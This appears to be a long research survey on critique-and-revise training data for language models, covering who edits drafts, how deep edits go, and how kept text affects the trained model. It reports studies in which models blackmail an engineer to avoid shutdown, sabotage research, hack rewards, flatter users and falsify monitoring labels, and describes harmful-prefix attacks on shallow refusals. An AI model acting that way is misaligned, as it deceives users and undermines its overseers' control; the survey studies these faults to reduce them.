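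A reviser in a pipeline that aims to change values can also learn to copy drafts instead of fixing them. Two of the five worked examples in Constitutional AI return the draft word for word, and a reviser that sees too many such examples may start to return bad drafts unchanged. A separate detector for bad drafts would help here too, but detectors for values are harder to build. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable detector may not exist for every quality, and that subjective tasks do not divide neatly into correct and incorrect answers.

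Even a complete and accurate critique does not guarantee a good revision. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 19 models revise texts up to eight times to meet rules that a program could check, such as an exact word count or a list of required words. After each attempt, the model received feedback on every remaining violation. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but the average for all 19 models was 55.5%, and the weakest, Qwen3 1.7B, scored 17.4%. Model size was a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter version and well above Qwen3 32B, which scored 56.0%.

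Jiang and colleagues examined how models err by asking them to lengthen or shorten the same text by different numbers of words. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much when shortening a text and add too little when lengthening it. Another Qwen3 model typically left the length unchanged for requests ranging from removing 10 words to adding 20. Each model's pattern was similar on new texts, so a developer can measure a reviser's length errors on a small sample and expect similar errors on other texts.

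An editor revising for values could plausibly correct too little or too much. Told that the café answer is too flattering, it might replace "wonderful" with "promising" and leave the forecast alone, or it might call a reasonable plan hopeless. A model trained on many over-corrected targets would learn to be harsh. Jiang and colleagues tested only rules about length and wording, so it is unknown how often either mistake happens with values.

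In their experiment, models also did better when editing another model's drafts than their own. Llama 3.1 8B met the length rules in 76.2% of cases when it started from its own drafts, and in 81.2% to 85.4% when it started from drafts by three other models. Those three also did slightly better on Llama's drafts than on their own. Because the advantage appeared in both directions, it can't be explained by one model's drafts being easier to edit. It also can't be explained by models failing to notice violations in their own drafts, since the program pointed out every violation. It may be harder for a model to move away from text that it would naturally write.

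In 84.8% of the failed attempts at an exact length, the model produced a text identical to one of its earlier versions. Deleting the earlier exchanges often got the model to write something new, but seldom led to success. For GLM-4 9B, it raised the chance of a new text on the next attempt by 49.2 percentage points, but the rate of eventual success by only 5.0 points. A pipeline with several rounds can therefore save money by stopping when a revision repeats an earlier one and passing the draft to a different editor.

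### Handing the drafts to a stronger model

A stronger model is usually better at both parts of the job. In the summary experiment, GPT-4 given only a prompt found 76% of the errors that people had marked, and using the separate detector reduced this to 61%. The best current models can also follow exact instructions almost perfectly, as the word-count results show. A stronger model costs more per draft than a small one but far less than a person. Lowet and Kurzeja used a stronger model as the editor for their small models. A developer whose own model is among the strongest doesn't have this option, which may be one reason Anthropic has Claude rewrite its own answers.

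A stronger model does not always write better targets for a particular trainee. Africa and Mani had a reward-hacking version of Llama 3.1 8B generate its own training answers, then replaced some of them with another model's answers. When half came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the reduction in reward hacking shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. When half came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. These must be relative changes, since the starting rate was only 22.78%. Africa and Mani suggest that the large model's answers may have been too unlike what the trainee would write. The experiment is weak evidence about editing, because the other models wrote new answers instead of revising existing ones. Part of the difference may also be noise, since the two series' results differed by more than 5 points even before any answers were replaced, when the procedure was the same.

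An outside model can also share the trainee's fault. In another test, the faulty models wrote several answers to each prompt, and an independently trained preference model picked the best one for training. Sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs, though by only 1.5 points on average. The preference model selected answers rather than editing them, but the result shows that an independent judge does not necessarily correct sycophancy. Developers train many models on human ratings, and those models may have learned to favor agreeable answers if the raters did.

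The stronger model also makes many choices that the critique leaves open. The only fault identified in a critique of the café answer may be that the answer ignores the sales forecast. The stronger model then chooses whether to discourage the user, suggest a test or ask how much they can afford to lose, and it writes the revision in its own voice. Over thousands of targets, the trainee learns these choices along with the correction. A developer who wants the stronger model's judgement in general may welcome this, but one who wants to correct a single fault has to keep the stronger model from changing anything else.

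### What people notice and what their edits cost

People can recognise a fault that every available model shares and apply a standard that no model has learned yet. The main drawback is time, since editing 10,000 drafts at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours.

The amount of editing accounts for much of that time. In *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, Devatine and Abraham (2024) timed four accounting experts as they corrected the same 200 model-written answers, with a reference text containing the right information. The measure that best tracked editing time, with a correlation of 0.81, counted how many new pieces an editor needs to build the final text when they can copy from the draft and the reference. Deep edits therefore take people a long time, especially when they have nothing to copy from. Someone correcting an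 answer about a family quarrel, for example, has at best a general principle to work from.

Besides typing changes, editors have to read the text and decide what is wrong with it. In an older set of translations that Devatine and Abraham also analysed, the same measure correlated at 0.82 to 0.89 with the number of keystrokes, but only at 0.55 to 0.73 with time. A subtle fault of judgement could take several minutes to find and ten seconds to fix, so asking for small edits may save less time than a developer expects.

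The usual way to save human time is to have people find the faults and a model do the rewriting. Scheurer and colleagues did this with their summaries and called the method imitation learning from language feedback. The annotators who wrote the criticism did not need to write well or match the model's style. When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, its annotators picked the better of two responses and could then either edit it themselves or give the model feedback so it could revise the response. Meta ranked the edited version above the two originals.

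*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent approach, in which annotators mark the passages they like and dislike and say why. The model that wrote the response then rewrites the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each rewrite produces a pair of a worse and a better version, and training on these pairs worked better than training on complete rewrites or on a choice between two responses. Because people choose which passages the model rewrites, almost all the other text stays as the model first wrote it, including any problems the annotators fail to mark.

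Users of writing and coding assistants already edit drafts for their own purposes, at no cost to the developer. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train on these edits. According to the paper, users have a stake in the result, so their edits should be reasonably good. But users may stop editing once a text is good enough for them, and a model trained to imitate that text will learn a half-corrected answer. In the paper's experiments, which used simulated users with hidden preferences, a combination of training methods worked better than any single one.

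Their mathematical analysis rests on two assumptions that show when user edits can be trusted. Write $e(y' \mid x, y)$ for the probability that a user with request $x$ changes the text $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ for the probability of $y$ under an ideal model, meaning roughly one whose answers need little editing. The first assumption is

$$\frac{e(y' \mid x, y)}{e(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

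If the ideal model is three times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, users must change $y$ into $y'$ three times as often as they change $y'$ into $y$. The second assumption is that users have some chance of turning any draft into the best possible answer. This assumption fails if a user never notices a certain fault, because that user has no chance of removing it.

User edits can also reward flattery, because Misra and colleagues measure the quality of an answer by how little the user changes it. If the café owner enjoys reading that the plan is wonderful, she will leave the sentence as it is, and the method will score it as perfect. An editor with no stake in the café is more likely to object to it. User edits are therefore useful for teaching a model how people like their emails written, but not for teaching it to tell users things they would rather not hear.

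### Choosing an editor when the target is a value

An editor can check a draft's facts against a source document or an answer key, but to revise its values, the editor has to judge how a principle applies to the case. Choosing between the model itself, a stronger model and a person mainly decides whose judgement shapes the revision.

Self-editing suits a model that can recognise a fault when asked but does not avoid it in its first answers. For example, the helpful model in Constitutional AI readily criticised its own advice on hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Self-editing also costs little and keeps the targets relatively close to the model's own writing. It is least suitable for a fault that the model classes as good behaviour, and the sycophancy results show that it can go wrong when the prompt does not name the fault. A clear principle is the obvious remedy, but Africa and Mani did not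 test one.

The case for a stronger model is strongest when the trainee is small and either fails to recognise the fault or revises badly. A model that leads on benchmarks may still be too agreeable, so the developer should first check that the stronger model's judgement on this particular value is the one they want. The trainee will learn that judgement from many small editing decisions that no principle covers.

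People are hardest to replace when a developer wants a model to hold a value that existing models lack or apply poorly. Having people edit every target is too expensive, but they can write critiques for a model to act on, and the developer can use their critiques to test which model could take over. For example, people could identify the faults in a few hundred drafts, and the developer could then have each candidate model critique the same drafts several times. The share of those faults that a model misses every time is an estimate of $s$, the share it never notices. If the trainee finds nearly all of them, it can edit its own drafts. If only the stronger model does, the developer has a reason to pay for it. If both keep missing the same faults, people will have to keep writing the critiques for similar cases.

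## How deep the edits must go to change a disposition

A developer has to tell the editor how much of each draft to change. Suppose a user writes, "Our safety report needs a second signature by tonight. My colleague normally checks the figures, but she is on a flight. I have her password. Can I sign for her?" The model drafts, "You can sign with her login. The report is due tonight, and nobody checks who signed. Tell her when she lands." An editor can revise this reply at four levels.

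| Level | Revision |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Using her account to approve it is fine. It has to go in this evening, and no one looks at whose name is on it. Let your colleague know after her flight." |
| Decision | "You can't sign with her login. The report is due tonight, so ask your manager who else can sign." |
| Reasons | "You can't sign with her login. Her signature would tell readers that a second person had checked the figures, which isn't true. The report is due tonight, so ask your manager who else can sign." |
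| Whole response | "Ring your manager now and ask for someone else to check the figures, or for a day's extension. People will trust this report because it has two signatures, so a late report is better than one that only you have checked. I can help you write the message." |

The number of changed words is a poor guide to how deep an edit goes. The first revision keeps only four of the draft's 21 words in their original order, yet it gives the same advice for the same reasons. Replacing "can" with "can't" in the draft would reverse the advice by changing one word, but it would leave in the remark that nobody checks who signed, which is an argument for signing. An editor who changes a decision therefore usually has to revise or cut the sentences that supported it.

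The levels can also change separately. The answer "Don't, because the system records every login and you would get caught" reaches the right decision for a bad reason, and a model that learned that reason might sign wherever the system keeps no records. An editor could correct the reason and keep the decision. A reviser who shares the drafter's view could rewrite a response completely and still recommend signing. To know how deep the edits went, a developer has to record whether each revision changed the decision and the reasons, as well as how many words it changed.

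### Right decisions with and without ethical reasoning

The best evidence on reasons comes from *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions by a model that works through tools such as email. They tested models in honeypots, which are fictional situations that give the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Claude Sonnet 4, the model they used for most of their training, took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged across honeypots for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

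Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate tens of thousands of situations similar to the test, then sampled responses to them. A judge model kept only the transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these (30 million tokens) lowered the misalignment rate only to 15%, although every target showed the right decision in a situation much like the test. Selecting transcripts by the score of Anthropic's preference model worked even less well. The researchers suspect that the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging good behaviour in these settings.

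The researchers then sampled new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that tells a model how to behave in a conversation, and removed the instruction before training. The best instruction combined six shorter ones they also tested. It told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and keep to established rules. If the model found a rule unjust, it was to say so loudly but leave the final decision to humans. After training on these responses, Sonnet 4 took the bait only about 3% of the time, and about 1% when the dataset grew to 85 million tokens. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results, so the instruction's advantage did not come from a larger dataset.

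Two published excerpts illustrate the difference. The assistant decides correctly in both, but it says much more about why in the second. In the first, sampled without an instruction, the assistant assesses damage to fishing vessels, and staff emails suggest sabotaging a rival system. It mostly weighs safety against delay and rejects sabotage in one sentence, as a threat to its integrity. In the second, sampled with the combined instruction, the assistant could falsify performance data to avoid an unfair comparison. It lists its obligations, explains why changing the data would be falsification, and plans to object to the comparison openly.

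The second assistant also describes itself as explicitly opposed to deception, in almost the same words as the instruction. The training target omits the instruction, so it presents this as the model's own view. Fine-tuning then trains a prompt's effect into the weights, as in Reflect.

According to the full post, the model wrote new responses under better instructions and did not revise earlier drafts. The shorter version on Anthropic's main website can give the wrong impression, because there Kutasov and colleagues attribute the fall to 3% to "rewriting the responses" so that they included ethical deliberation. The honeypot result is therefore evidence that targets should contain reasons, but it doesn't show that editing is the best way to add them.

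How much a model learns from a target response evidently also depends on the prompt stored with it. One of the tested instructions told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. According to the appendix, placing this instruction before well-behaved responses during training reduced misalignment more, because the targets then showed good conduct despite a push towards bad conduct.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

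Training on situations that closely resemble a test can lower the test score without changing much else. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also built their dataset of advice on users' dilemmas, which they call difficult advice. A typical user could reach a reasonable goal by getting round some form of oversight. The full pipeline has six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections that separate prompts can address.
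2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft a prompt for each scenario.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it, following written guidance.
5. Sample a response under an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have a new instance of Claude rewrite the response against the relevant section of the constitution.

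The guidance for step 4 is mainly about realism. Users should not introduce themselves by name, for example, or supply long and well-organised background.

Three million tokens of this data lowered the misalignment rate as much as 85 million tokens of honeypot data. Kutasov and colleagues then removed one step at a time. When they skipped step 4, which improves the prompts, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's rate. When they skipped step 6, which rewrites the responses, it was 19%. They describe the rewrite as a 19-fold reduction, which implies a rate of about 1% for the full pipeline, but the post's introduction gives the rate as zero.

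In the blackmail test, the model reads emails revealing that Kyle, an employee, plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Models that choose blackmail often call it an ethical grey area and then appeal to their goal. In a published example, the model trained on difficult advice considers five options, rejects blackmail as manipulation to preserve itself, and accepts the shutdown as a legitimate company decision. None of its training examples required it to act through tools. The model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment than models trained on honeypot data.

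Other experiments in the post didn't use revised responses. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on a large collection of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with those for difficult advice because they measure only blackmail and come from a different starting model. In a related experiment on a smaller model, the improvement from such documents survived later reinforcement learning. The stories describe a character's reasons as well as its actions, which fits the idea that reasons matter, but Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether any set of stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked equally well.

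### How much of the gain was due to deeper edits

Sonnet 4 started at 22%, and training on the drafts from step 5 lowered that only to 19%, although the model had written them under an instruction to follow the constitution. Most of the reduction came from rewriting those drafts. The rewrite could have given better reasons, corrected bad advice, brought the answers closer to the constitution, made them clearer, or done several of these at once, so the result doesn't establish that deep edits change dispositions and shallow ones do not. The post reports no control in which Claude rewrote the same drafts only for clarity, or replaced only the reasons, though both would help separate these possibilities.

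It also does not report how much of each draft changed. In the sample transcript, a security architect at a power grid asks how far automated defences should act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and explains why operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should set it. The transcript includes only the finished answer, so a reader can't tell whether the reviser added this reasoning or only tidied it.

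Other material in the appendix suggests that the edits may have been light. Claude was told that the documents about the constitution would probably need only minor edits and that it could copy a good document unchanged. The appendix does not include the matching instructions for difficult advice. If they were similar, small changes may have produced nearly the whole drop from 19% to 1%. If Claude usually wrote a new response from scratch, the drop is evidence that rewriting whole responses works.

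Training on responses sampled under an instruction, without any revision, also gave different results on the two datasets. It lowered the rate to about 3% with honeypot prompts but only to 19% with difficult advice. Any of several differences could explain the gap. The honeypot data was about ten times larger and much closer to the test, its instruction was different, and its drafts may have contained more explicit reasoning. A developer should therefore test the unrevised drafts before revising them, because a better instruction to the drafter is sometimes enough.

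The training data was also closer to the test than the change of format suggests. To generate the scenarios, Kutasov and colleagues first gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They then asked Claude for relevant principles from the constitution. The models and most of the tests were Anthropic's. Kutasov and colleagues note that they worked mainly with two sizes of model, that other developers may get different results, and that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

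A separate benchmark, *AM-Bench* (2026), offers some support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 7% of its scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2%. Sonnet 4.5 is one of only two production models that Anthropic trained on the honeypot data, whereas Sonnet 4.6 came after the company adopted its newer methods. But the two models differ in many other ways, so these results don't show that revised responses caused the improvement.

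The original scenarios are also losing their value as a test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a small replication of the blackmail and espionage scenarios, in which the models did so well that it could not show whether a new method helped. The paper calls for harder, less public scenarios. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described new cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI.

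### Deleting bad steps compared with starting again

The closest comparison of edit depth outside Anthropic is in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*. Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records of an agent using tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the records to include harmful actions, such as lowering another program's priority so that the agent's own task would run faster. In a second version, Gemini removed the harmful actions and kept the rest, which cut one sample record from eight tool calls to five. For a third version, Gemini generated harmless records from the same task descriptions.

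Dixit then tested how often each trained model leaked confidential information in one of the agentic misalignment scenarios.

| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| An ordinary public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Records generated as harmless | 15.5% |
| Records with harmful actions deleted | 24.6% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |

Deleting the harmful actions made almost no difference, while starting again removed nearly half of the increase over the original model. Dixit concludes that the bad intent had spread through the whole record, so text an editor would keep could still carry it. Similarly, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that even paraphrasing an entire dataset reduced an unwanted trait only slightly.

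The deeper edit in Dixit's experiment also changed the drafter's instructions. Gemini wrote the third version under a prompt for harmless behaviour, but the records behind the second version came from a prompt for harmful behaviour, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting again from the effect of a better prompt. Each leaking rate also comes from a single test prompt, and the records contained no written reasoning. Deletion is also an unusually weak edit. It removed bad decisions without replacing them with better ones, so the trainee never saw an agent consider the harmful option and reject it.

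### Training that changes only the first words

A target can be new from beginning to end and still cause only a shallow change in the trainee. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied this in models trained to refuse harmful requests. For a request $x$ and a harmful answer $y$, they measured how much safety training had changed the model's prediction at each position $k$:

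$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

$p_{\text{base}}$ is the pretrained model and $p_{\text{aligned}}$ is the same model after safety training. The difference between the two was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, in both the Llama 2 and Gemma models tested.

A few opening words made even a model without safety training look safe. The pretrained Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The model had learned in pretraining that text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore succeed by teaching the model little more than how to begin its answers.

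To see why this is a weakness, split a harmful answer $h$ into its first token $h_1$ and the rest:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\, p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability that the model begins one. If the model does begin one, it will probably still finish it. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases.

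A simple change to the training data reduced this to 2.8%. The researchers used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, the refusal came after the opening of the harmful answer, which was up to 100 tokens long and often cut off mid-sentence. The loss covered only the refusal, so the model learned to recover from a harmful opening without learning to write one. They also trained the model on its own answers to ordinary requests, and its general quality score fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

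Critique-and-revise pipelines normally leave out such recoveries because a revision is meant to read as a first answer. But each bad draft already has a matching revision, so the material for recoveries exists. A developer could put the opening of the café draft, "What a wonderful plan!", before some of the revised answers and compute the loss only on the revision. Nobody in these studies tried this with flattery or other faults of judgement, where there may be no standard opening comparable to a refusal.

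### Why later words may teach less

Since 2024, researchers have offered two explanations for the concentration on early tokens. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that later words are too predictable to teach much. A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If $z_t$ is the score of the target token at position $t$ and $p_t$ its probability, the loss at that position changes with the score as follows:

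$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial z_t} = -(1 - p_t).$$

Fine-tuning pushes up a target token's score with a strength of 0.98 if the model gave that token a probability of 2%, but only 0.05 if the model gave it 95%. The first word of a refusal may be improbable for a model that was about to help, but most of the remaining words are probable once that word is in place.

Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for the model's weights. If the next token always has a probability above $1-\varepsilon$ after some point, the gradient of the model's predictions from there on is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the weights can affect the scores. But they note that a probability of around 0.5 is already high for open-ended writing. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the limit is $C$, so the proof no longer guarantees a small gradient. The measured probabilities do rise sharply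 after the first few tokens, which makes the argument plausible, but the theorem alone does not establish it.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that early tokens receive stronger training signals because they influence everything that follows, and that these signals weaken along the response. They found the same pattern in a newer Llama model, where the difference from the pretrained model fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones. The tokens that the pretrained model still favoured were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. The effect may be concentrated in certain words as well as certain positions. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) traces safety behaviour to a small set of tokens whose probabilities differ most between a safety-trained model and its pretrained version.

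The two explanations suggest different edits. If predictability is what matters, an unexpected reason in the third sentence can teach the trainee a good deal, while a stock polite phrase there teaches it almost nothing. If position itself matters, the same reason would teach it more near the start.

### Reasons that may not drive the decision

Training a model to reason about safety before it answers seems to spread the change more evenly across its output. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that the trained model differs greatly from the original throughout its responses to safety prompts, but only slightly on general prompts. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment, then a decision, and then its reply. The change from training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. Apparently, the reply needs little additional training once the model has learned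 to make the decision.

A change over many tokens can still leave bad behaviour in place. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied models trained on the safety reasoning of stronger models. The trained models learned the pattern of reasoning but could keep unsafe behaviour they had before this training.

The written reasoning may also come after the decision. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open models that reason before answering. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether each model would eventually refuse, using only its internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier's balanced accuracy was up to 88% (50% is chance). They also looked for passages where the reasoning seemed to swing between refusing and complying. In about 74% of these, the outcome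 was already settled, meaning that at least 95% of the answers sampled from that point went the same way.

A pipeline that adds reasons to its revisions could therefore produce a model that makes the same decisions and explains them better. It could also change the decisions, because training on the later words changes the same weights that produce the early decision. In the difficult-advice experiment, training on revised responses changed conduct far more than training on the unrevised drafts. The revised responses contained explanations addressed to the user and no hidden reasoning, and Ri and colleagues did not study that kind of training. They found that existing methods for improving safety reasoning mainly made models refuse more requests, including harmless ones. A developer who adds ethical reasons to targets should check for the same side effect.

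### Small edits with wide effects

There is also good evidence that very small changes in training text can alter a model's disposition if they all push in the same direction. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model was instructed to love a particular animal while paraphrasing sentences faithfully. Some sentences were unrelated to animals, and others insulted that animal. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness so that the experimenters could discard poor ones. Models trained on the paraphrases still picked up the preference for dolphins or eagles, even when the paraphrased sentences insulted the animal.

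These edits changed the wording of each sentence but not its meaning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect in Llama 3.1 8B with a liking for tigers and traced it to a single direction in the model's internal activity. This suggests how thousands of barely noticeable word choices can add up, because each pushes the model slightly in that direction. But a liking for tigers is far simpler than a refusal to blackmail, and the preference came from the paraphraser's own inclination. An editor that follows a critique but is otherwise neutral may not push the model as consistently.

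Changing a model's decisions on one narrow task can also change its behaviour elsewhere. Dixit's review of earlier work describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that the models behaved badly on requests unrelated to coding. It also cites Soligo and colleagues' finding that general misalignment is more stable than misalignment confined to one task and easier for a model to learn. If good conduct spread in the same way, a modest set of corrected decisions could be enough to change a disposition, even without explanations.

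The honeypot data seems to contradict this, since 10,000 correct decisions lowered misalignment by only seven points. Perhaps Sonnet 4 had little to learn from these decisions, because it had written the responses itself and already avoided the bait 78% of the time in the tests. Insecure code, by contrast, differs sharply from what an assistant normally writes. The instructed responses that brought the misalignment rate down to 3% also contained reasoning that Sonnet 4 rarely gave unprompted. This explanation agrees with the argument about predictable tokens, but no experiment has tested it on revised drafts.

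The size of an edit may matter less than whether it repeatedly adds something the trainee would not have written. For example, an editor might change only one sentence per draft, replacing every remark like "nobody checks who signed" with a reason about the people who rely on the report. This may teach the trainee more than rewriting the whole answer with reasons it would have given anyway. A developer can check for this before training by computing the trainee's loss on only the changed words. A low loss means the edits add little, but a high loss can also come from an unfamiliar writing style, so someone still has to read the edited sentences.

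## What the unedited text carries into the trained model

When an editor changes one sentence in a draft, the rest stays as it was, and the training loss counts the unchanged words the same as the new ones. Those unchanged words can keep the model close to its old behaviour or teach it new habits, depending on who wrote them and under what instructions.

### The average effect of a kept token

Take one position in a training target and write $s$ for everything before it, meaning the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. The trainee gives each possible next token $v$ a score $z_v$ and a probability $p_\theta(v \mid s)$. Suppose the token in the target comes from a distribution $q(\cdot \mid s)$. For any one target token $y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $z_v$ is $p_\theta(v \mid s) - 1$ if $v$ is $y$, and $p_\theta(v \mid s)$ otherwise. Averaged over the tokens that $q$ could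 have supplied, this becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}\right] = p_\theta(v \mid s) - q(v \mid s).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$ has the same gradient as the average loss, because the two differ only by a term that does not depend on the trainee. Training on sampled tokens therefore moves the trainee, on average, towards the distribution the tokens came from.

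Suppose a model continues "Your plan is" with "wonderful" 60% of the time, "promising" 30% and "risky" 10%. If the same model writes the drafts and is then trained on them, 60% of its unedited drafts contain "wonderful", and each of these raises that word's score with a strength of 0.4. The other 40% each lower it with a strength of 0.6. These effects cancel, so at the start of training the unedited text doesn't change the model on average.

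This balance ends once training changes the model's probabilities. If edits elsewhere have lowered its probability of "wonderful" to 40%, the unedited draft text still contains the word 60% of the time. That text now pushes the word's score up with a total strength of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and down with 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, for a net push of 0.20 back towards the original 60%.

The balance is absent if the drafter differs from the model being trained. A copy of the model instructed to be encouraging might write "wonderful" 90% of the time, and training on the text kept from its drafts would push the word's probability up with a strength of 0.30 from the first step. Constitutional AI also used a different drafter, since about 27% of the pretrained model's targets were unedited answers by the helpful model.

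Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, work out what this means for a model's internal state. They altered a teacher model by adding a fixed vector $\Delta_T$ to its internal activity, had it write number sequences, and trained a student copy to find a vector $\Delta_S$ that reproduced them. For small vectors, the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla L \approx F(\Delta_S - \Delta_T) + \bar{\xi}.$$

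The Fisher matrix $F$ measures how much each direction of change alters the model's predictions on the training text. The term $\bar{\xi}$ is the error from training on one sampled token at each position instead of the teacher's full distribution.

Setting $\Delta_T$ to zero gives the case of text from an unaltered drafter, though Chen and colleagues did not study edited drafts. The gradient is then $F\Delta_S$ plus the error, so the pull back to the starting model grows with the distance the trainee has moved. The pull is strongest for changes that affect the predictions on the kept text and absent for changes that do not. For example, if training is meant to change how the model judges forecasts, a kept compliment works directly against that change, while a kept sentence about opening hours hardly affects it.

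The cancellation also holds only on average. Any particular set of drafts contains chance patterns, and a trainee that sees the same drafts many times will start to learn them. The drafts must also be sampled at temperature 1 for the cancellation to hold. At temperature 0.5, which makes likely words even more likely, the model in the example would write "wonderful" 78% of the time, and training on its unedited drafts would make it more flattering than before.

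Africa and Mani's control runs on unrefined answers nearly test the prediction of no change. Three of the four faults barely changed on average, though reward hacking fell. Their models always chose the most probable token, which rules out exact cancellation.

Research on forgetting gives better evidence that training on a model's own text preserves its existing behaviour. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model learned a series of tasks while retraining on a few of its own answers to earlier prompts, after a filter had removed the poor ones. Without replay, Qwen2.5-7B lost an average of 13.93 points on earlier tasks. With a replay budget of 10% it lost 0.65 points, and even with 1% it lost only 2.29. However, the replayed answers came from tasks on which nobody wanted the model to change, while the unedited text in critique-and-revise training answers prompts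 on which the developer wants new behaviour.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reports a similar effect for a method that trains a model on its own successful answers and draws new ones as the model changes. The method matched ordinary fine-tuning on the new task while staying closer to the original model, even though it never trained on bad answers as examples to avoid. *Retaining by Doing* lists safety behaviours among the things such training could help preserve. The same training would presumably help preserve unwanted behaviours too.

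### When kept words teach something new

The calculation assumes that a kept token still follows the text it followed in the draft, which is no longer true after an edit. In the café draft, "The location is good and the menu is clear" came after "What a wonderful plan!", but in the revision it opens the answer. The original model may rarely have begun with a plain remark about the location, so training on it teaches the trainee to begin more soberly, even though the drafter wrote every word of it.

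Review also selects what stays. Suppose the critic objects to half of the drafts that say "wonderful" and lets all the others through. Among the drafts that survive at this position, "wonderful" appears in 30 out of 70, or 43%. The kept text then pushes the word down from 60% before the trainee has seen a single replacement. In general, if $a(v)$ is the chance that token $v$ passes review, the kept tokens follow

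$$q_{\text{kept}}(v \mid s) = \frac{p_0(v \mid s)\, a(v)}{\sum_u p_0(u \mid s)\, a(u)},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model. Selection has an unwelcome side as well. Kinds of flattery that the critic never notices pass every time, so they make up a larger share of the surviving text than they did of the drafts.

How the editor produces the revision also matters. A person who deletes a phrase leaves the other tokens as the drafter sampled them, but a model that writes out the whole revised answer generates every word again and could have changed any of them. A program that compares the two versions will mark the copied words as unchanged, even though they reflect the reviser's preferences as well as the drafter's. If the reviser has an unwanted inclination, it can affect which words are kept and which are replaced with synonyms, even in sentences the critique never mentioned.

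### A trait with one shared probability

A toy case shows how much kept text can weaken a correction. Suppose a model shows some trait at 80% of the positions where it could, and suppose a single probability $\rho$ governs all of them. An editor replaces a share $f$ of the positions, chosen at random, with text that never shows the trait. The share of positions in the training data that still show it is $m = 0.8(1-f)$, and the average loss is

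$$L(\rho) = -m \log \rho - (1-m)\log(1-\rho),$$

which is lowest at $\rho = m$. Replacing a tenth of the positions therefore lowers the trait only from 0.80 to 0.72. Replacing three quarters lowers it to 0.20.

The two kinds of text balance when the trait's rate is 0.72. The replaced tenth pushes the rate down with a strength of 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072, and the kept nine tenths push it up with a strength of 0.9 × (0.80 − 0.72) = 0.072. More passes through the data would therefore not lower the rate further.

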